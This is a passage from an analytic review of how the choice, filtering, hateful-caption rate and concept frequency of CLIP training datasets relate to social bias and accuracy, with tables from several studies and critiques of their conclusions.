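| DataComp's own selection | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

No architecture made a significant difference. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of model size added only 0.010, while the same increase in the logarithm of dataset size added 0.062. The dataset-size result had a p-value of 0.037, which is significant at the more common threshold of 0.05 but not at the 0.01 threshold Ghate and colleagues use. They don't report how much of the variation each factor explains.

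They conclude that the choice of dataset matters most and that filters designed to improve performance tend to increase bias. The first conclusion fits the table, but the second is less well supported. The regression tests each family only against CC12M, and DFN's interval overlaps all the others. CommonPool also has a slightly higher value than DataComp's selection from it, the reverse of what we'd expect if filtering increased bias.

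CC12M is also an unusual baseline because it is small and its builders replaced people's names with a generic token. Several of the text tests represent race or gender by people's names, so a model that has hardly trained on names may score low because it hasn't learned them. And 8 of the 26 tests involve no people, so a weak model that can't distinguish a violin from a rifle would appear less biased in this regression.

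This last problem also affects the paper's other main finding, that bias often rises with performance. The reported correlations between bias and accuracy on a suite of 35 tasks range from about 0.3 to 0.8. For flowers and instruments they are between 0.44 and 0.82, but only one of the significant positive correlations concerns people (0.35, for race in pictures). For gender, two are negative (−0.51 and −0.27), which means that more accurate models were relatively more favourable to men. Mostly, then, more accurate models associate weapons more strongly with unpleasant things, which few people would call harmful.

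A high $d$ also doesn't necessarily lead to harmful behaviour. Ramos and colleagues found no consistent link between a CLIP model's bias and that of larger systems built on it, although *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that associations in embeddings carry over to image search.

### A different measure gives a different answer

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports better results for filtered data. The study tested 194 models from 24 training datasets for reliance on spurious correlations and scored each model by its accuracy on the group it classified worst. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, and the hard cases are usually blond men. In UrbanCars, it has to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may suggest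 the wrong answer.

Models with more parameters did better on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.68) but not on UrbanCars (0.05). The size of the training set remained a useful predictor on both, at 0.59 and 0.41. These are average accuracies for some of the datasets, in percent:

| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs | 74.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 |
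| DataComp's selection | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| DFN, 5 billion pairs | 83.4 | 86.2 | 77.0 |

Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. That figure compares a web collection with an enhanced version of DFN that also contains synthetic training data, so the gain can't be due to filtering alone. In the table, DataComp's selected subset does about as well as the pool it came from, and the two DFN sets differ by 13 to 14 points on the bias tests even though they were selected with similar filters.

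The results don't really contradict those of Ghate and colleagues, because a model can recognise blond men well and still place African American names closer to unpleasant words. But they do mean that describing a corpus as "filtered" is too broad to predict harm unless we specify which filter and which harm.

### Hateful captions and criminal labels

A curator can also measure offensive language directly. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They ran the hate speech detector Pysentimiento on each caption and counted those it gave a probability above 0.5 of being hateful, targeted or aggressive.

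The detector flagged 0.298 percent of the captions sampled from LAION-400M and 0.344 percent of those from LAION-2B. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. These rates imply about 1.2 million flagged captions in all of LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B. Some are violent pornography, but the detector also flagged captions about a personalised T-shirt with "shut up" in its slogan and a plea to burn a pair of trousers.

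Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION's builders drew on worse parts of Common Crawl as they expanded, an explanation repeated in a later version of the audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). They also point to LAION-2B's looser CLIP filter. The increase comes from comparing these two collections, so it doesn't show that every larger crawl will be more hateful.

To see what happened to the models, they took OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 in two versions, one for each dataset, and OpenAI's model of the same design. They tested them on portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. Each model had to pick one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". These are percentages of faces:

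| Training data | "Human being", everyone | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |
| LAION-400M | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION-2B | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

The alarming jump from 14.0 to 77.4 percent is hard to attribute to hateful captions, which became only 0.05 percentage points more common. The comparison involves only two models, and the newer one also trained for longer, on about 32 billion examples instead of 13 billion.

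The labels also affect the scores. Seven of the eight are insulting, and caption writers would hardly ever use the eighth for a portrait because they leave out the obvious. No label fits well, so a small change in similarity can decide the result. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65, but the test multiplies similarities by 100, so a shift of about 0.02 in cosine similarity, if it were the same for every face, would be enough to produce that rise. The shift is still in a harmful direction, and a careless developer could well build a product with similar labels.

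Other label sets give calmer results. Agarwal and colleagues had already shown that adding one suitable label could sharply reduce the number of crime labels. When Gadre and colleagues tested DataComp's models with labels that included race and gender, no group received a non-human label more than 0.1 percent of the time. (They had also blurred the faces in the training pictures.)

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, extended the test to 14 models trained on the two LAION datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser. More data increased the rate of criminal labels for Black and Latino people in the larger models but reduced it in the smaller ones, according to a summary of the paper. The rate of hateful captions was the same for large and small models trained on the same dataset, so that rate alone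 can't predict whether more data will make a model apply criminal labels to these groups more or less often.

### Separating the source of the data from its size

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared six models to separate three factors: the size of the encoder, the amount of data and its source. They measured how often a model gave faces a crime label, and how unequally. A gap of 0.5 means that one group received the label 50 percent more often than another. For race, the gap is an average over all pairs of groups. These are the results for FairFace:

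| Training data | Encoder | Crime labels | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | ViT-B/32 | 8% | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 6% | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | 5% | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | ViT-L/14 | 13% | 0.23 | 5.28 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 3% | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 3% | 2.65 | 4.02 |

The data source clearly matters. With the large encoder and 400 million pairs, replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's made the gender gap more than nine times as large and halved the race gap. With the small encoder, the gender gap shrank instead. The paper summarizes the gender results inconsistently, crediting LAION's data with better gender fairness in the abstract but describing the models trained on it as systematically more gender-biased in a later section.

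The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that more LAION data worsened every measure of bias. The race gap fell for the small encoder, and in a second set of photographs the large encoder's gender gap fell from 3.10 to 1.24. The frequency of crime labels barely changed on either set when the data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. The fivefold increase that Birhane and colleagues reported for Black men therefore seems to depend heavily on their labels, their photographs or both.

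Relative gaps can also hide how many people a model mislabels. If women and men are equally common, a gap of 2.18 and an overall rate of 3 percent correspond to rates of about 1.4 and 4.6 percent. For OpenAI's large model, the rates would be about 12 and 14 percent. It treats women and men far more equally but gives a crime label to more people of both genders.

Dataset size may matter more for subtler judgements. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the traits that CLIP models attribute to people from their faces alone. The more data a model had trained on, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases. Perhaps a model needs many captions to pick up prejudices that people seldom write down.

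### How often a concept appears

A corpus can also do harm by containing too few examples of a concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how performance depends on the number of relevant training examples. They studied 10 CLIP models, 24 image generators, five training datasets, and 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests.

For each concept, they searched the captions for the word and used an image-tagging model to search the pictures. They then counted the pairs in which both matched. Performance followed a simple pattern:

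$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of matching pairs and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples therefore helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern also held when they counted captions alone, so a curator can use it without analysing any pictures.

Common concepts might also be easier because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. One check used a model trained on 200 million LAION pairs after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures were removed. Accuracy fell, but it still rose with concept frequency. The same was true of models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a very different mix of concepts. Frequency is therefore a robust predictor of accuracy, though neither check varied the frequency of a single concept while keeping the rest of the data fixed.

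More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets, so combining several web collections won't necessarily supply the missing examples. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

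Failing to recognise a wormsnake rarely hurts anyone, but captions are presumably also scarce for things that matter more, such as religious dress or medical devices. Caption counts can be used to predict that a model will know little about these things, but not whether what it does learn is a stereotype.

### What a curator could check before training

The four measures differ a lot in how well researchers have tested them:

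| Measure | What it has predicted | Compared across | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a word appears with women or men | How strongly CLIP links the word with either gender | Thousands of words, in 12 CLIP models and two image generators | Rebalancing the pairs cut the largest occupational gap by 4.5 to 9 points |
| Share of hateful captions | More criminal labels in larger models, fewer in smaller ones | Two corpora, 14 models | Not tested in these studies |
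| How often a concept appears | Accuracy on that concept | 4,029 concepts, in 34 models | Adding worldwide captions raised landmark recognition by 13 points |
| Type of filter | Stronger associations in one study, mixed results for worst-group accuracy in another | About two dozen corpora, 131 and 194 models | Changes what a model recognises and how easily printed words mislead it; not isolated for social bias |

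Word counts have much better support than the other two measures because a single corpus gives a separate prediction for every word or concept. This let Girrbach and colleagues check thousands of predictions about gender, whereas researchers have so far compared the rate of hateful captions with models' behaviour for only two datasets. Retraining experiments also give some support to both word counts and the rate of hateful captions, but those experiments changed the pictures along with the captions.

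Counting the words that appear beside different groups of people takes more work than running a hate speech detector, because someone has to label the pictures first. The detector needs only the text. It is useful for finding captions that nobody should train on, but a low score is poor evidence that the resulting model will be fair, since words like "nurse" and "ceo" can be linked to particular groups without being hateful.

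Curators can compute three properties equally easily: the share of caption words that also appear as text in the image, the share of captions that mention position or absence, and each group's pass rate through a filter. Retraining experiments on real web image-caption pairs have shown an effect on models only for the first.
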